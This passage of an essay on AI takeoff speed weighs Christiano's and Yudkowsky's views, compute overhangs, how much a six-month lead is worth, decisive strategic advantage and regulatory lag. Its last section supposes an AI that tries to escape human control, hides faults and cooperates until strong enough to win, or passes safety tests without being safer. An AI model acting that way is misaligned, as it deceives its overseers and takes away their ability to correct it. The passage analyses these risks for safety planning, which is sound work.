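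Christiano's view also had conditions. He expected trillions of dollars of investment to crowd the field of AI first, leaving few large improvements for any one project to find. He attributed AlphaGo's rapid rise to a large company entering a field where individual programmers had driven progress. His view would move towards Yudkowsky's if the world spent $1 trillion on AI research in a single year after spending only $100 billion in total before then. He also thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people at first refused to use AI in AI research, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then changed their minds.

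Yudkowsky replied that a field can attract a lot of money without much of it going to the approach that matters. Governments were spending far more on other weapons when physicists built the first reactor. In his view, someone could spend $1 billion on the right approach to AI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it.

Christiano has the better argument as long as the strongest AI comes from methods that many companies already use. Several companies now train large language models with broadly similar methods, which makes it hard for one to get very far ahead. Getting ahead would be easier if the next important method came from outside this line of work. According to Alexander, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff.

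### Limits that depend on assumptions

Smooth growth in hardware makes some surprises less likely, but each of these limits requires more than the hardware trend.

| What it limits | What else has to be true | What could remove the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps caused by hardware alone | Developers use new chips as they arrive, and budgets grow steadily | A long pause in training, or a sudden increase in spending |
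| The lead of one project over the next | Rivals can buy similar chips and learn similar methods soon afterwards | Secret methods, or much faster progress |
| Surprise for people who follow the trend | They follow a measure that predicts important abilities | A threshold on that measure that nobody has located |

The first limit could fail if governments banned large training runs for two years while total computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year. If the largest run after the ban took up the same share of capacity as the largest run before it, it would use 6.8 times as much compute. At 1.2 SD per tenfold increase, that is a gain of about 1 SD in a single step, even though chip production stayed on trend. Better software developed during the ban would make the step larger. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* calls such unused computing power a "compute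 overhang" and lists a moratorium on large runs as one possible cause. A sudden increase in the money available for chips would have a similar effect.

Extrapolating a trend can sometimes produce an accurate forecast. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the past progress of Go programs and predicted that they would overtake the best humans in four years, which was only about a year too early. But progress then slowed, so the same extrapolation made shortly before AlphaGo appeared would probably have given a later date.

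Language models have been harder to forecast. A commentator quoted by Alexander argued that even OpenAI's researchers, who believed in larger models, could not have predicted in 2015 that interesting behaviour would begin at around a billion parameters and become impressive at around a hundred billion. They could infer from the trend that models would get better at predicting text, but not what this would make the models useful for.

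### What a six-month lead is worth

If one project is *L* years ahead of another and effective compute grows by *g* orders of magnitude a year, the leader has 10^(*gL*) times as much effective compute. At tenfold growth a year, a six-month lead gives the leader half an order of magnitude more effective compute, or about 3.2 times as much, which corresponds to about 0.6 SD.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Leader's advantage after six months | Difference in skill |
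|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 2.2-fold | 0.4 SD |
| 10-fold | 3.2-fold | 0.6 SD |
| 50-fold | 7.1-fold | 1.0 SD |
| 1,000,000-fold | 1,000-fold | 3.6 SD |

The last row uses Greenblatt's guess for the first year after AI automates all AI research. The other three cover the range of recent growth. In a profession of two million people, a lead of 0.6 SD separates the median worker from someone at the 73rd percentile. Near the top, it separates the 2,700th best worker from roughly the 320th best. A lead of that size could decide which company wins a contract, but it would be of little help in taking over the world.

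All of this assumes that the second project follows the same path six months later. A rival with better algorithms may catch up sooner, and one that cannot buy enough chips may never catch up. The 1.2 SD figure is also probably too high for present systems, and a lower figure would make the differences in the first three rows smaller.

Smooth growth keeps leads small only while growth is slow enough. If effective compute grows a millionfold in a year, a project six months behind trails by a factor of a thousand, even though neither project has made a discontinuous jump.

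### Large differences in power

Gradual improvements in technology have given some countries overwhelming power over others. Rifles became only a little more accurate every decade, but the European countries that could make them had a decisive advantage over countries that couldn't, and used it to conquer much of the world.

Kokotajlo applies similar reasoning to AI in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, which restates and then corrects his earlier argument that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), meaning enough power to dominate the world, without any sudden jump. He thinks a technological lead of 30 years was probably enough for this during the Industrial Revolution. If an AI takeoff is 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology today.

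He explains that he was wrong to assume the leader would keep the same lead in years as everyone sped up. That would be like two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart and stay three seconds apart as they accelerate, while the distance between them grows. But most new ideas in AI may be public, and public ideas help both the leader and its rivals. If the leader has a stock of secret ideas that would take its rivals three years to discover, and public research then becomes ten times as fast, the rivals need only about four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would have to find secret ideas far faster than before.

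Kokotajlo concludes that the correction greatly weakens his original argument but does not rule out a decisive advantage. A single company might do 30 percent of the important research, which he thinks would probably be enough if it held that share at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. The company might also gain control of a government through lobbying, without fighting it. Leaks and spying may not speed up as much as research does. When a reader asked whether power depends on how many ideas ahead a project is, rather than how many years, Kokotajlo accepted that it might, in which case a shrinking lead in years would matter less.

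Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time if progress accelerated. He doubted that a company could do the same.

A smooth hardware trend also leaves open how long the crossing takes and whether a new algorithm causes a jump.

### Time for laws and safety tests

Legislatures and safety researchers can fall behind AI progress even when it is predictable, because their work takes time. If a law takes three years to draft, pass and bring into force while effective compute grows tenfold a year, it will apply to AI with a thousand times the effective compute of the systems it was written for. By the SD estimate, an AI that matched the median of two million professionals when drafting began would rank about 320th among them when the law took effect.

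Predictable trouble does not guarantee a prompt response either. Yudkowsky describes Covid as a fairly smooth process that came in waves people could foresee over the short term. Governments still did not rush to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had most of the doses they needed. This is only one case, and governments acted quickly on some parts of the pandemic.

The speed of takeoff also affects which preparations are useful. If takeoff is slow, people can test systems just below human level and involve governments as events unfold. If it is fast, the main safety methods have to be ready in advance, without practice on similar systems. Alexander therefore suggests that people who expect a slower takeoff should spend less effort on settling every technical detail beforehand and more on being able to steer governments and companies.

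More controversially, OpenAI's leaders argued that it might be safer to reach powerful AI soon, while there was less spare computing power to cause a sudden jump. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers would have powerful systems to experiment on, legislators would know what they were regulating, and the public would have started to adapt. One commenter guessed that time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for safety research.

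Whether a pause helps depends on that ratio. Another commenter estimated that pausing for six months now would mean losing about three months during takeoff, because hardware would keep improving. On those figures, a pause is worthwhile if a month during takeoff is worth less than twice as much as a month now, and harmful if it is worth ten times as much. Neither the three-month estimate nor the tenfold figure is based on measurement. A third commenter objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so companies can't just choose a slow takeoff. A company that hurries may make takeoff start sooner without making it last longer.

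### Can people fix problems as they appear?

If each AI is only slightly more capable than the last, its failures should be only slightly more dangerous. Some people therefore expect developers to handle dangerous systems like faulty products, by finding what went wrong and fixing it in the next version. The first AI to try to escape human control would probably fail, which would warn developers before a later one could succeed. Developers could also use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe.

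This argument is good for faults that people can see and that do limited damage, but weaker for faults that an AI has a reason to hide. An AI too weak to win a conflict with people might cooperate until it, or a group of similar systems, was strong enough. Meanwhile, these systems would be useful and mostly obedient, so companies would have reason to install more of them. Each one would add little to the risk, but together they might become impossible to control. A developer who corrects an AI's failures on safety tests without understanding their cause may also end up with an AI that passes the tests but is no safer.

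Developers also need enough time to make the correction. Suppose they take six months to notice a fault, find its cause and test a remedy. According to the table of leads, at tenfold growth a year the newest system is by then about 0.6 SD beyond the one on which they tested the remedy, so there is a fair chance that the remedy still works. At a millionfold a year, the difference is 3.6 SD, and success on the older system is little reason to trust the remedy on the new one. Developers could shorten the delay by using AI for safety research, but people would then have to judge work they might not fully understand. Developers could also stop training until the remedy was ready, if their competitors agreed to stop too.
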